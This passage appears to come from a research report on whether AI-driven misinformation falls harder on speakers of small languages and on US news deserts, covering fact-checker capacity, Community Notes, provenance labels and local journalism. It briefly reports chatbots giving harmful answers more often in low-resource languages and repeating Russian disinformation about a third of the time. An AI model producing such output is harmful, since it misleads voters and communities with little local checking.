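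The paper's results also fit a milder conclusion, that safety training is unfair to speakers of low-resource languages but still helps them. Before safety training, Llama 2 produced harmful answers at similar rates in high-resource and low-resource languages, 77 and 80 percent. Afterwards the rates were 36 and 57 percent, so the drop in low-resource languages was a little over half as large.

An experiment in the paper suggests that targeted training can close much of such a gap. The researchers tested 20 classifiers, programs that flag harmful text, on standard American English and 50 other English dialects. Average accuracy was 83 percent on standard American English and 67 percent on the other dialects. Training on dialect examples almost eliminated the difference, although classifiers still missed more harmful text in six dialects. The dialects share most of their vocabulary with standard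 English, which has abundant data, so the same method may achieve less in Hausa or Quechua.

Another remedy is to translate everything into English and use the stronger English tools. Lucas and colleagues object that translation can strip out the cultural context a system needs to recognise harm. It also adds delay and cost, and users of some scripts already pay up to 5.6 times as much for an equivalent exchange. The objection about context is weaker for fact-checking than for hate speech, because an election date is easier to translate accurately than an insult. However, the muddled polling places in the Spanish answers show that even practical terms can go wrong.

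### Recognising AI-made media

Chatbots are much better at rejecting familiar falsehoods than at recognising fabricated pictures. The Brennan Center for Justice, an American law and policy institute, tested both abilities between February and August 2026. In *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, Ahmed (2026) describes how the researchers took false claims from the profiles and posts of people who deny election results and put them to six chatbots. All six consistently declined to endorse the claims, even under pressure, but they made smaller errors. Claude, for example, correctly explained why one bribed election worker could not rig an election, but added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present, which no state requires.

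The researchers then used AI tools to make fake election images, video and audio, and asked chatbots whether the material was authentic. Most chatbots answered incorrectly, even about images they had generated themselves.

GPT-5's high scores on political images in the deepfake detector tests seem to conflict with this result, but those were AUC scores rather than shares of correct verdicts, and the two studies used different images and products.

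Part of the problem should be fixable by having chatbots check for the provenance labels that California's AI Transparency Act now requires in AI-generated images. In a follow-up test, Ahmed (2026) found that most chatbots were not checking for them (*Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law*). Reading a label does not depend on the user's language, so this fix would help speakers of small languages as much as anyone, though it would not catch fakes from tools that add no label.

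For the cloned voice message, a chatbot would probably have been more useful for interpreting election law than for assessing the recording.

### Is the gap narrowing?

None of these studies gave the same multilingual test to successive generations of models, so the evidence for a trend is indirect. Models now refute well-known election falsehoods about as reliably in Spanish as in English. On practical questions, GPT-5.5 scored higher in Spanish than four of the other five models did in English, so a Spanish speaker's choice of chatbot can matter more than the language they use.

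Better models do not necessarily help equally in every language, though. Gemini was the second-best model in English and still lost at least 20 points in Spanish. De la Fuente and colleagues think the gap is unlikely to close by itself because it comes mostly from omissions rather than missing knowledge. If so, developers could narrow it by measuring completeness in each language and training for it. GPT-5.5's drop of only seven points shows that a much smaller gap is possible.

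The part of the gap caused by models' weaker reading and writing in low-resource languages will probably shrink as models improve. Better models will not fix the shortage of local evidence, because they cannot supply records that nobody has published. De la Fuente and colleagues advise election officials to recognize that their websites directly affect the accuracy of AI answers, to remove old pages, and to keep current ones readable by search software. In the invented case, the office in the capital could start by posting its list of open polling stations online, where a chatbot could find and translate it for the schoolteacher after five o'clock.

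## Fact-checking organisations and the help they can lend

A chatbot can find a debunking only if somebody has published one. A few hundred specialist organisations do much of that work. The Duke Reporters' Lab, a journalism research centre in the United States, has tracked them since 2014. Ryan (2026), in *2026 census*, reports 437 active projects on June 1, 2026, in 116 countries and 70 languages. That is more than twice as many as at the end of 2016, but below the peak of 464 in 2024. Ten projects opened in 2025 and more than 30 stopped publishing. Every continent except Australia lost a few projects, though new ones appeared in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and South Sudan.

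Most of these organisations are small. The International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN) certifies fact-checkers that meet its standards. Its *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026) draws on a survey of 141 organisations in 71 countries. Of those that replied, 62 percent had ten or fewer full-time employees and 36 percent had five or fewer. Three-quarters had budgets under $500,000, and 14 percent had no more than $20,000. During 2025, 38 percent cut staff and 23 percent added some. Large organisations made up a bigger share of the replies than a year earlier, perhaps because some small ones had closed or had not replied.

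Fact-checking organisations are spread unevenly across languages. Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo (2025), in *Community Notes*, sorted 185 IFCN members by the main language in which they publish. English had 59 organisations, while 24 of the 48 languages represented had one each. Danish had a member, but Urdu, with more than ten times as many speakers, had none. Counting only main languages exaggerates the gaps, since 61 percent of the organisations in the IFCN survey publish in more than one language at least occasionally.

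A single organisation provides little capacity. Saju and colleagues cite a worldwide estimate that works out to about five checks a week per organisation. Community B in the queue model struggled at three checks a day, and it would need four average organisations to reach even that rate.

### Funding since 2025

Meta started paying outside fact-checkers in December 2016. These partners rate suspicious posts, and Meta can show a post rated false to fewer people, attach the check and notify users who shared it. A fact-checker that leaves the programme therefore loses both the money and a way to reach the audience. According to the Duke Reporters' Lab's *2025 census* (2025), nearly 160 fact-checking projects, about a third of the world total, took part in early 2025.

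Meta announced the end of its fact-checking programme in the United States in January 2025. The closure of USAID, the US foreign aid agency, then reduced spending on media in Eastern Europe, Asia, Africa and Latin America. The International Fact-Checking Network found that 45 percent of organisations reported lower revenue in 2025, but it does not separate the effects of the two events. 23 percent of organisations described their finances as sustainable, 67 percent as vulnerable and 9 percent as in crisis. Of the 85 organisations that answered a question about their dependence on Meta, 38 percent got more than half their revenue from the company.

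The survey also found that Meta provided an average of 34 percent of organisations' revenue, down from 46 percent in 2024. That figure calls for caution, because the averages for all revenue sources add up to about 128 percent. Some of these averages probably leave out organisations that received nothing from that source.

Outside the United States, Meta was still paying fact-checkers in late 2026. The Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, cites media reports in *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* that Meta renewed contracts for 2026 at lower funding. On September 9, Meta announced a test of user-written notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America. It hopes the notes will make the fact-checking programme unnecessary but has given no timeline, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with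 Community Notes* (2026). Loupia's *Meta teste les Community Notes en Amérique latine* (2026) reports that the public cannot see the notes during the test and that fact-checking continues alongside it.

LatamChequea (2026), a network of 47 fact-checkers, counts 14 Latin American organisations in Meta's programme. The region's most immediate funding question is whether these organisations will keep their contracts after 2026. The Mexican fact-checker Verificado (2026) reports that in November, fact-checkers from 20 countries appealed to platforms, governments and funders to protect reliable information in Latin America.

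### What a published check achieves

Reading a correction makes people's beliefs more accurate on average. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, cite a 2020 review of 30 studies by Walter and colleagues, which found that corrections made political beliefs more accurate by an average of 0.29 standard deviations. If beliefs follow a bell curve, the average person who read a correction holds a more accurate belief than 61 percent of those who did not, compared with 50 percent if corrections had no effect.

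Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood tested how long the effects of fact-checks last in *The Global Effectiveness of Fact-Checking* (2021), with simultaneous experiments in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom. Fact-checks reduced false belief by at least 0.59 points on a five-point scale, and most of the effects were still detectable more than two weeks later. That is long enough to counter a false claim about polling day, but it is little evidence of how a fact-check would fare against a vaccine rumour that people hear repeatedly for years. The results varied little between countries, so a fact-check may help a reader in Lagos about as much as a reader in London, provided it exists and the reader sees it.

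The researchers in these experiments showed participants the fact-check, but outside the laboratory few people who see a claim ever see the check. Andrew Guess, Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler recorded Americans' web browsing around the 2016 election and found that fact-checks almost never reached the people who had read the false stories. Chuai and colleagues found that notes on X cut later reposts by 61 percent but total reposts by only 15 percent, which implies that about three-quarters of the reposting had already happened when the typical note appeared.

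This limits what extra capacity can buy. For people who already believe a false claim,

share of false belief removed = share of claims checked × share of believers who see the check × share of those it persuades

As an invented example, suppose fact-checkers cover 20 percent of false claims, a quarter of believers see each check, and the check persuades 40 percent of those who see it. The checks would remove 2 percent of the false belief. Covering every claim would raise that to 10 percent, and hiring more checkers could not raise it further. If every check also reached every believer, the figure would be 40 percent. This is why a region with a popular radio station and two reporters might do better than one with ten reporters and no audience.

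The formula leaves out people who have not yet heard the claim. A fast check can protect them if a platform restricts the post or the check reaches them first, so speed can help more than the ceiling suggests. The share of people a check persuades probably also depends on the claim. Someone who wants to vote has little reason to resist news that the polling stations are open, but a partisan may resist a correction about a favourite politician.

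Patchy coverage could itself do harm. In a 2020 experiment by Pennycook and colleagues, warnings on some false headlines made the unmarked ones seem more accurate. Andreou and Sirivianos suggest that false content in badly covered communities could look verified for the same reason. People who never see warnings have no reason to read anything into their absence, so the effect seems most likely among people who see both marked and unmarked posts, such as bilingual users who read English posts with notes and Greek posts without them.

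### Notes written by users

Volunteers could in principle check claims in languages that have no professional fact-checkers. To find the notes that appeal to people who usually disagree, X's Community Notes system fits a model to all the ratings that volunteers give, which in its basic form is

predicted rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's general helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

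The viewpoints are numbers that the model infers from past ratings. The last term accounts for approval from like-minded raters, so the helpfulness term reflects the remaining approval across viewpoints. X publishes a note when its helpfulness term is high enough and it passes further tests. The method needs ratings from raters on both sides, and a language with few speakers may not have enough of them.

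Stewart and colleagues examined 671,358 notes from September 2024 to June 2025, more than 90 percent of them in five languages. The last column of the table is the number of notes multiplied by the share published, divided by the 303 days in that period.

| Language | Notes written | Share published | Published per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 413,950 | 7.8% | 107 |
| Spanish | 62,753 | 9.2% | 19 |
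| Turkish | 14,621 | 16.5% | 8 |
| Serbian | 1,818 | 24.3% | 1.5 |
| Polish | 5,523 | 5.8% | 1.1 |
| Arabic | 2,269 | 7.3% | 0.5 |
| Persian | 1,019 | 10.2% | 0.3 |

Arabic, with hundreds of millions of speakers, got about one published note every two days. Serbian got nearly three times as many, so a small but active group of volunteers can achieve a lot. Another 48 languages had fewer than 100 notes each, and 42 of those had none published. Volunteers wrote 391 notes in Hindi, 96 in Tamil and 4 in Telugu. India joined the programme only in April 2024, which may explain part of the shortage, and some Indian users may prefer to write in English.

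Greek notes on X seem to go unpublished partly because they get too few ratings. Andreou and Sirivianos analysed 2.3 million notes with at least five ratings, from data released in June 2026. Only 1,921 were in Greek, with a median of 19 ratings, compared with 37 overall. X had published 149 of the Greek notes, or 7.8 percent, against 10.9 percent for all languages. The Greek rate rose to 11.7 percent once the researchers adjusted for the number of ratings, so X's rule does not seem to disadvantage Greek notes that people rate. Of the ten language groups they examined, only Hindi stayed below the overall rate after the adjustment. The adjustment is imperfect, because publication attracts more ratings.

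More raters would not solve every problem. Andreou and Sirivianos found that raters divide between left and right and also along a second line, which they interpret as trust in institutions. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that left and right judged alike, X published 72 percent of those that divided raters least on the second line and 12 percent of those that divided them most. Some of the rejected notes may have been poor, but the topics that stood out most on this second line were COVID and Ukraine, both common subjects of organised deception.

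Notes are also slow. The Oversight Board cites studies of X that found average delays of 26 and 65.7 hours. Chuai and colleagues found a median of 18 hours, which is probably lower in part because a few very late notes raise the averages. These figures combine all languages, and the wait is probably longer where ratings arrive slowly.

Meta built its system from X's published code, but at the time of the board's opinion the system worked in only six languages: English, Spanish, Chinese, Vietnamese, French and Portuguese. The Latin American test uses one of them, so Meta will learn little from it about how notes would work in Quechua. A fact-checker's rating can lead Meta to show a post to fewer people, but a published note does not. Meta notifies people who had already reposted or commented on the post, which should help the note reach some of the original audience.

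Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, looked for notes on posts that the news agency AFP's US bureau had checked since April 2025, and found them on 3.0 percent of the Instagram posts and 20.5 percent of the X posts. Meta replied that its notes label twice as many US posts a day as its fact-checkers used to, and that the programme is young. Both sets of figures can be true, because volunteers may annotate different posts from those professionals choose. For a threat model, the total number of notes matters less than whether they reach the dangerous claims.

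The Oversight Board objects to replacing fact-checkers with community notes partly because notes often rely on fact-checkers' work. On X, however, Stewart and colleagues found that only 3.2 percent of notes directly cited an IFCN member. X published 12.7 percent of those notes and 8.1 percent of the rest, but this difference may arise partly because fact-checkers choose claims that are easier to settle. If the only fact-checker working in a language closed, volunteers writing notes in that language would lose a useful source, though most notes already don't cite fact-checkers.

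### Lending forensic experts

If a community lacks checkers, others can do some of the checking for it. WITNESS's Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which handled the deepfake cases from Ghana and Cambodia, has done this since 2023. A journalist, fact-checker or human rights group submits a suspicious recording, and forensic specialists run several detection tools on it. If the results conflict, the specialists can trace related accounts or look for similar images, as they did with the photo of the Ukrainian soldier. They then report what they found and how confident they are, or say that they cannot tell. Whoever submitted the recording still has to explain the finding to the public.

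anlen describes the analysis as real-time but gives neither turnaround times nor the total number of cases. The five published cases show what kind of help the force provides, but not whether it could cope with a busy election week.

In theory, communities can get claims checked faster by sharing experts. If ten communities like B in the queue model pooled their work, they would receive 20 claims a day and could check 30, and the average delay would fall from a day to 2.4 hours. This estimate is too optimistic because it assumes the experts act as one fast checker, when they would actually work on separate checks. Pooling still keeps claims from waiting for one busy expert while another is idle. The benefit shrinks when all the communities need help at once, for example during a war that fills several countries' chat groups with fakes.

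The value of outside help with checking also depends on how well the other steps work. In the earlier four-step example, outside experts who repair a weak checking step raise the share of false claims whose correction reaches the audience from 7 to 66 percent. If findings also reach the audience only one time in ten, the same help raises that share from 0.8 to 7 percent.

### Reusing checks from other languages

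Software can look for earlier checks of the same claim in other languages. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (Milner, Foster and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool within a browser extension that has more than 140,000 users. A user submits a link or file, and the tool extracts the text and pictures. One service compares the first 100 characters of the text with a multilingual database of debunked claims and shows matches above a set score, with links to the original checks. Another uses more of the text and searches for similar meaning. A third compares pictures with known fakes, which requires no translation.

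The tool's menus come in ten languages, including Greek and Hungarian but no African language other than Arabic. Milner and colleagues report no accuracy figures for the matching. In a survey of 72 people at a fact-checkers' conference, overall satisfaction was 3.56 out of 5. The respondents came mostly from well-equipped organisations such as AFP and Deutsche Welle, so the score is weak evidence of how useful the tool would be to the schoolteacher in the invented case.

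Volunteers already manually cite fact-checks from other languages in their notes. Stewart and colleagues found that 31 percent of non-English notes citing an IFCN member link to at least one organisation that publishes mainly in another language. More than half of the Japanese notes that cite a member do so, and X publishes 25 percent of Japanese notes with such citations, compared with 12 percent of all Japanese notes. Italian notes also often cite organisations that publish in other languages, but these notes are not published at a higher rate. A foreign-language source evidently doesn't always put raters off, but readers who cannot understand the linked page have to trust the note's account of it.

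Matching a claim to a known hoax can mislead when the claim's truth depends on local facts. Software might match the voice message about flooded polling stations to a hoax from another country, but floods do sometimes close polling stations, and the match could not establish whether this district's were open. It would be a reason to telephone the election office, but somebody would still have to make the call.

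### Where signed records fall short

Provenance standards could reduce the need for checks by giving genuine files a signed history. The experts surveyed by Loth and colleagues preferred them to detectors, although one called coordination "a massive challenge". The best known is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. A camera or editing program that supports it attaches a signed record of how it made or changed the file, which other software can verify.

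The record helps only if the device creates it, the publisher's software preserves it, and the platform keeps and displays it. If any of them doesn't support the record, the viewer sees an ordinary unsigned picture. Some newer phones and cameras sign their pictures, but many older and cheaper ones do not. Chat apps and social networks often strip attached data when they compress a file.

Differences in support therefore multiply across the links. Suppose that 80 percent of devices, publishers and platforms support the standard in one country, and 20 percent do in another. If support at each link is independent, 51 percent of files in the first country arrive with a usable record, compared with 0.8 percent in the second. A fourfold gap at each link becomes a 64-fold gap for the viewer. The gap is smaller if the same newsrooms tend to have both good equipment and good software, but the newsrooms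 that benefit are then those that needed the least help.

Foreign donors can pay for cameras and software, but they have less influence over which chat app a district uses and none over whether its residents know what a missing record means.

### What outsiders cannot supply

Outside organisations can most easily help with work on the file itself: forensic analysis, image searches, translation and comparison with old checks. They can help much less with noticing a claim. The voice message circulated in private chat groups, where no foreign monitor would have seen it, and only someone who knew the election rules would have found it suspicious. The rapid response force depends on somebody sending it a file. It can strengthen a weak newsroom, but it will receive no files from a place without a newsroom unless another local group acts as the contact.

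Some evidence is also available only locally. A local reporter can check whether a politician's accent is right, or find people who attended a rally when a candidate claims the footage of it is a deepfake. Note writers on X face a similar problem, because raters favour notes that link to reputable sources, and in many places the relevant facts are not online. Stewart and colleagues suggest that poorer communities may lack both the sources and the time to write notes unpaid.

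A laboratory abroad can establish that a voice is cloned, but people are more likely to hear the finding before the vote if it comes from a radio presenter or teacher they know. Such people can be easy to threaten. In the IFCN survey, 65 percent of organisations reported harassment or threats in 2025. Ryan gives the example of Rosie Pioth, who founded Fact-Check Congo. Her reporting on a 1982 airport bombing brought her threats, and she then left her country, the Republic of the Congo. A fact-checker in exile can still translate and publish, but can no longer investigate in person.

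## Places without local news

Local reporters do much of the checking that requires someone to be there, though few call themselves fact-checkers. Suppose a recording circulates in which a county sheriff seems to tell a public meeting that deputies will ignore a court order. A fact-checker in another state can run a detector on the file and email the sheriff's office, but the reporter for the county's weekly paper was at the meeting and has the sheriff's mobile number. She may also hear about the recording early, because people in the county tell her about things like this.

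A local reporter's ordinary coverage also helps. If the paper reported last week that every polling station would open, a message about closures looks odd to anyone who read the article, and a chatbot or a distant fact-checker can find it later.

A strong local newsroom cannot always determine whether a clip is fake. In January 2024, a clip spread in which a high school principal in Baltimore County, Maryland, appeared to make racist remarks. Few American places have better local news. *The Baltimore Banner* alone has 100 journalists, according to Rebuild Local News' *New Local Journalist Index Reveals 2026 Data on Local News Crisis*. Local reporters soon published a union leader's view that AI had produced the clip, but police did not arrest the school's athletic director over the fake until April, after consulting forensic analysts.

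### Counting news deserts

A news desert is a place with no locally based source of news. Northwestern University's Medill School of Journalism counts them in the United States by county. *Land of Lincoln, Land of Loss* (Medill Local News Initiative, 2026) counted 238 in October 2026, about 8 percent of all counties. That was 26 more than a year earlier, the largest rise in at least five years. *The State of Local News 2025* (Metzger, 2025) reported that another 1,525 counties had only one source in 2025, usually a weekly newspaper.

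Medill's researchers start with lists from press associations and industry groups, then check the outlets themselves. Where possible, they read several editions of a newspaper to see whether it covers local government, such as school board meetings. They leave out advertising sheets, community newsletters and AI content farms. They use software to check the largest online networks, such as Patch, which has more than 11,000 local sites. A Patch site counted only if at least two of its ten most recent stories were original and from the past month, and 535 sites qualified in 2025.

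The 2026 report covers commercial television news for the first time, according to the Medill Local News Initiative's *Inside the 2026 State of Local News Report* (2026). Adding a type of outlet can only reduce the number of counties counted as having no local news, so it does not explain the increase.

Counting news outlets by county can hide gaps. What Works' *Digital startups are a bright spot* (2025) notes that Massachusetts has no news deserts on Medill's map, although a town with a strong outlet may border one with none. County counts can also miss coverage from outside. In a reader comment on MediaPost's *Starved For News*, Gordon Borrell of the research firm Borrell Associates objected that a radio network covers news in a dozen Nebraska counties listed as deserts. A county's verification capacity depends less on where a newsroom is located than on whether one of its reporters will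 take a call from the county and, if necessary, drive there.

A similar project in Brazil, *Atlas da Notícia*, counts by municipality. Its 2023 edition found no news outlet in 2,712 of the country's 5,570 municipalities, or 49 percent. About 26.7 million people lived in the municipalities without one. The 49 percent cannot be compared with the American 8 percent because Brazilian municipalities are smaller on average than US counties. The trends are easier to compare. Brazil's total had fallen by 256 since the previous edition, partly because new online outlets opened, while the American total keeps rising.

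Counting journalists rather than outlets gives a better estimate of how many claims can be checked in a place. Rebuild Local News, which campaigns for public policies to support local journalism, and the software company Muck Rack estimate that the United States has the equivalent of 7.8 full-time local journalists per 100,000 people, down from about 40 in 2002. At that rate, a county of 13,000 people would have one. They also found that 77 percent of counties had no education article naming a local community in the first three months of 2026. That figure is probably too high, because they could confidently tie only about 182,000 of their 4.2 million articles to a place.

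Southern Illinois shows how quickly verification capacity can disappear. In June 2026, Paddock Publications closed at least 13 of its 20 newspapers in the state with little notice, creating five news deserts, according to the Medill Local News Initiative. A 130-mile stretch across five southern counties now has essentially no local journalism. The region's surviving daily, *The Southern Illinoisan*, has three news reporters for an area the size of Massachusetts and New Jersey combined. Molly Parker, who used to work there, told Medill that in the outlying counties "no one's getting there routinely." Parker and colleagues at Southern Illinois University are trying to fill some of the gap with a nonprofit news service that employs students and freelancers. It launched in October with a $100,000 grant, which might pay for one or two experienced reporters for a year.

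### What residents use instead

In a July and August 2025 survey for Medill, Qualtrics asked 1,000 people which local news sources they relied on. Half lived in news deserts and half in counties with plenty of news. Among people in news deserts who follow the news daily, 51 percent got local news from non-journalistic sources such as social media groups, influencers, friends and family, according to Medill's article as quoted in beSpacific's *With no local news, those in news deserts turn to social media*. That group had at most 500 people, so the margin of error is at least four percentage points and the true share could be below half.

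Social media groups were the most common daily source, at 42 percent, followed by local television at 41 percent, friends and family at 33 percent, influencers at 30 percent, and local radio or news podcasts at 25 percent. A correction could therefore still reach most of these people. A television station in a city two hours away might well correct a hoax that affects the whole state, but it is less likely to send someone to one county's polling stations.

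Heavy use of social media for local news is also normal outside news deserts. Pew Research Center's *Local News Fact Sheet* reports that 52 percent of American adults get local news from online forums such as Facebook groups, and 36 percent from influencers. Pew includes people who use these sources only sometimes, so its figures should be higher than Medill's, which cover daily use. Still, Pew's figures give no reason to think that people in news deserts are unusual in how much they use social media for local news.

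The survey's comparisons between its two groups are more informative. In news deserts, 46 percent of people trusted local news, compared with 59 percent in the well-covered counties. Only 9 percent had spoken to a journalist in the past five years, compared with 22 percent. Someone who has never met a reporter is less likely to send a suspicious voice message to one. And if trust is lower because there is no familiar paper, a correction from a distant newsroom may persuade fewer people.

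### What happens after a newspaper closes

Newspapers often close in places that are already losing people and money. In a simple comparison of places with and without a paper, some effects of that decline would therefore look like effects of the closure. Researchers have found several ways to separate the two sets of effects.

The *Cincinnati Post* closed on the last day of 2007, when a business agreement with its larger rival expired. The two papers had set that date thirty years earlier, so local politics in 2007 could not have determined the timing. In *Do Newspapers Matter?* (2013), Sam Schulhofer-Wohl and Miguel Garrido compared Kentucky suburbs that had depended heavily on the *Post* with those that had not, before and after it closed. In the dependent suburbs, fewer candidates ran for local office, incumbents won more often and turnout fell. The estimates are imprecise because they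 come from only one closure. Turnout was still lower almost three years later, but the other effects had faded.

*The Effect of Newspaper Entry and Exit on Electoral Politics* (Matthew Gentzkow, Jesse Shapiro and Michael Sinkinson, 2011) covers far more cases, using data on American daily papers from 1869 to 2004. It compares changes in turnout in counties where a paper opened or closed with changes in counties where the number of papers stayed the same. An additional paper raised turnout by about 0.3 percentage points, and most of the effect came from a county's first paper. Losing the last paper should therefore reduce turnout more than losing one of several.

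Closures also seem to make voting more partisan. In *Newspaper Closures Polarize Voting Behavior* (2018), Joshua Darr, Matthew Hitt and Johanna Dunaway matched counties that had lost a paper with statistically similar counties that had not. Split-ticket voting (backing different parties for different offices) fell by 1.9 percent where a paper had closed. The researchers suggest that people turn to national news, which contains more partisan cues. Matching can account only for differences that researchers measure, so this is weaker evidence of cause and effect than the Cincinnati study.

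Lenders appear to notice the loss of scrutiny when a local newspaper closes. Pengjie Gao, Chang Lee and Dermot Murphy found in *Financing Dies in Darkness?* (2020) that local governments' borrowing costs rose by 5 to 11 hundredths of a percentage point after a closure, or about $650,000 for a typical bond issue. They compared counties that lost a paper with neighbours that kept theirs. They also used the spread of Craigslist, a website that took classified advertising from newspapers, because the timing of its arrival in each city was unconnected to local governments' finances.

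On a bond paying 3 percent, their estimate amounts to 2 to 4 percent more interest. Rebuild Local News reports a much bigger gap, with borrowing costs about 17 percent above average in states with fewer local journalists. The two figures measure different things, and a comparison between states can easily include the effects of other factors that lead lenders to charge some states more.

Corruption is harder to study because researchers see only the cases that prosecutors bring. In *No News Is Bad News* (2024), Ted Matherly and Brad Greenwood compared federal court districts that lost a major daily newspaper, before and after it closed, with districts that had not lost one. Corruption charges rose by about 7 percent after a closure. Prosecutors could have become more active for some other reason, but losing reporters who might have tipped them off should, if anything, have reduced charges.

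The best evidence on how local news affects political knowledge comes from *Press Coverage and Political Accountability* (2010), in which James Snyder and David Strömberg used accidental differences in how well newspapers' sales areas match congressional districts. Where the match is poor, newspapers write less about the local representative because many of their readers live in other districts. People in those areas knew less about their representative, who also did less for the district.

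### Does weaker oversight mean more deception?

Together, these studies give good evidence that people who lose a newspaper know less about their officials and hold them to account less. They do not show that AI deceives those people more often. That would follow only under three conditions, none of which the studies measure: someone aims false claims at the county, the lost paper would have checked those claims and reached readers in time, and residents have no other way to find out the truth.

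Most of the remaining papers are weeklies, so their corrections can come too late. If a false claim can appear on any day of the week, a print-only weekly whose reporter checks it immediately still waits an average of three and a half days for the next edition. At the speed used in the queue model, where a claim reaches half its audience in six hours, it would reach about 95 percent before the correction appeared. For a fast-moving hoax, a county with a print weekly is barely better off than a news desert. A paper that posts its correction online at once can do much better, although Editor & Publisher's *Medill releases 2026 State of Local News Report* (2026) describes a 50 percent drop in traffic to local newspapers' websites. A print weekly is more useful against a slow rumour, such as one about a vaccine.

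The most direct test so far found no sign that people in news deserts read more unreliable news than people elsewhere. In *An evaluation of online information acquisition in US news deserts*, Greene, Pisharody and colleagues used browsing data from millions of desktop users of Microsoft Edge in August and September 2021. They compiled a list of more than 1,300 low-quality news sites, each flagged by at least two of four sets of raters, and counted visits to them by county. The median was 721 views per million page requests in counties with no newspaper, 1,302 in counties with one and 1,461 in counties with more than one.

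Those medians make news deserts look better than they are, since the average difference was close to zero, both before and after the researchers adjusted for population, income, education, broadband, race and voting. The top of the widest 95 percent confidence interval was about 160 extra views per million in news deserts, so the data are consistent with a modest increase in exposure but not with a doubling. Search engines and social media also did not send people in news deserts to these sites more often. There was some evidence that people in news deserts read more national news, which fits Darr and colleagues' explanation for the decline in split-ticket voting, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of three analyses.

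This result is serious evidence against the idea that misinformation floods into places without newspapers, but we can learn much less from it about whether anyone there can check a local claim. The data would not have included the cloned voice message, which travelled through chat groups, or a rumour in a Facebook group. They also predate cheap voice cloning and come from a year without a national election. Greene and colleagues acknowledge that even if people in news deserts see no more false information than others, they might be worse at recognising it or more resistant to fact-checks.

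If a later study finds more deception in news deserts, the lack of a local newspaper will be only one possible cause. Metzger's figures show that these counties also differ from the rest of the country in many other ways.

| Measure | News deserts | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Median household income | $61,595 | $77,719 |
| Below the poverty line | 16.4% | 12.5% |
| Bachelor's degree or higher | 20.5% | 36.2% |
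| Median age | 43.5 | 39.2 |

Age could matter a good deal. In a 2019 study of Facebook users by Andrew Guess, Jonathan Nagler and Joshua Tucker, Americans over 65 shared several times as many links to fake news sites as the youngest adults did. Greene and colleagues did not adjust for age. Fewer than half of the residents of news deserts can get the fastest internet connections. Slow internet makes it harder for them to look things up, but it may also reduce the amount of fake video they watch. Poverty can leave people with less time to check a claim and make a fraudulent offer more tempting. A new newspaper would not change any of these conditions.

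### Sites that pose as local newspapers

Some publishers exploit people's trust in local news with websites that look like local papers but carry partisan or paid-for material. Researchers call these sites "pink slime," after a cheap filler in ground beef. In June 2024, NewsGuard counted 1,265 in the United States, slightly more than the number of daily newspapers with websites. Many of them predate modern language models and fill their pages with simple templates and public data, so the figure is not a count of AI-written sites.

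The largest group belongs to Metric Media, a conservative network of more than 1,000 sites associated with the businessman Brian Timpone. A 2020 *New York Times* investigation found that political operatives and public relations firms had paid for articles in the network. Left-leaning groups run smaller networks. NewsGuard's total also included 167 sites that it linked to John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff who moved to Moscow and publishes Russian disinformation. The security company Recorded Future reported in 2025 that his network had added at least 200 sites that year, aimed at several countries, and used modified versions of Meta's Llama 3 AI model to write their articles.

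Others want advertising money. Oregon Public Broadcasting reported that after the *Ashland Daily Tidings* in Oregon closed in 2023, someone took over its web address and published what appeared to be AI-rewritten stories under the names of real journalists who had no connection to the site. Companies with better intentions can also do harm. Poynter reported in April 2026 that Nota, an AI company that had set out to serve news deserts, shut down its news sites after journalists found dozens of plagiarised quotes, phrases and photos. Copied local journalism doesn't help a community check claims, because nobody at such a site does any original reporting.

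Greene and colleagues tracked nearly 1,300 of the partisan sites and found that they had almost no traffic, with no significant difference in visits between news deserts and other counties. AI makes it cheap to open another thousand sites, but it does not bring readers to them.

Web traffic does not capture all of their influence, because some networks also print papers. Before the 2022 election, Illinois households received partisan papers in the mail that looked like local news. Some were printed by Paddock, the company that later closed its own papers in the south of the state. A site can also lend credibility to a claim that spreads elsewhere, since people may see a screenshot of a headline from a plausible-sounding paper without visiting its website. Chatbots can also spread the claims. When NewsGuard asked ten of them about stories from Dougan's network in 2024, they repeated the false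 claims about a third of the time. Those models are now out of date, but a county with no real newspaper may still be a data void that an imitation can fill.

### Checking by word of mouth

Small communities have ways to check claims without a newspaper. In a town of 4,000, many people know the sheriff, and anyone can drive past the polling station. Borrell argues that such places often have little news beyond school sports and children's achievements. A person who spreads a lie there also has to keep living among the people it fooled. On this view, people in a news desert may be better able to verify claims than people in a suburb that has a newspaper but where nobody knows the neighbours.

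Asking acquaintances about a rumour works better when more people know the truth at first hand. Suppose someone asks 20 acquaintances whether the polling station is open. If one resident in 20 has seen that it is, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one of the acquaintances has. If only one resident in 100 knows the answer, as might be the case for a county board decision made in a thinly attended meeting, the chance is 18 percent. This calculation treats acquaintances as a random sample. Real acquaintances tend to know the same things, so asking more of them helps less than the calculation suggests.

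Word of mouth should therefore work well for checking reports of a flooded road or a closed school, but badly for a forged recording of a private meeting or a false claim about state election law, which few residents could refute from their own experience. Metzger made a similar point to MediaPost, arguing that people in a close-knit community may feel well informed but lack an outside source and a way to hold those in power accountable. For example, the sheriff's friends can tell a caller whether the recording sounds like him, but they may be the wrong people to ask whether he broke the law.

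Gossip also spreads rumours, and a false message becomes more credible when a trusted neighbour passes it on. A newspaper can correct a rumour for all its readers at once, while a neighbour who has learned the truth has to tell people one at a time. We don't know whether gossip does more to spread rumours or to correct them in a typical small county. Researchers could find out by tracking similar local rumours in counties with and without a newspaper, recording how long each one lasted and who stopped it.

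## Elections in smaller democracies

Fact-checkers have some advantages in a national election that they lack with a county rumour. Reporters are already paying attention, and an official body can state who is standing and when people can vote. But fact-checkers also face a fixed deadline. Fakes in Slovakia, Ireland, Moldova and South Africa give some idea of who corrects such claims, how quickly, and whether a country's size makes much difference.

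### The fake recording in Slovakia

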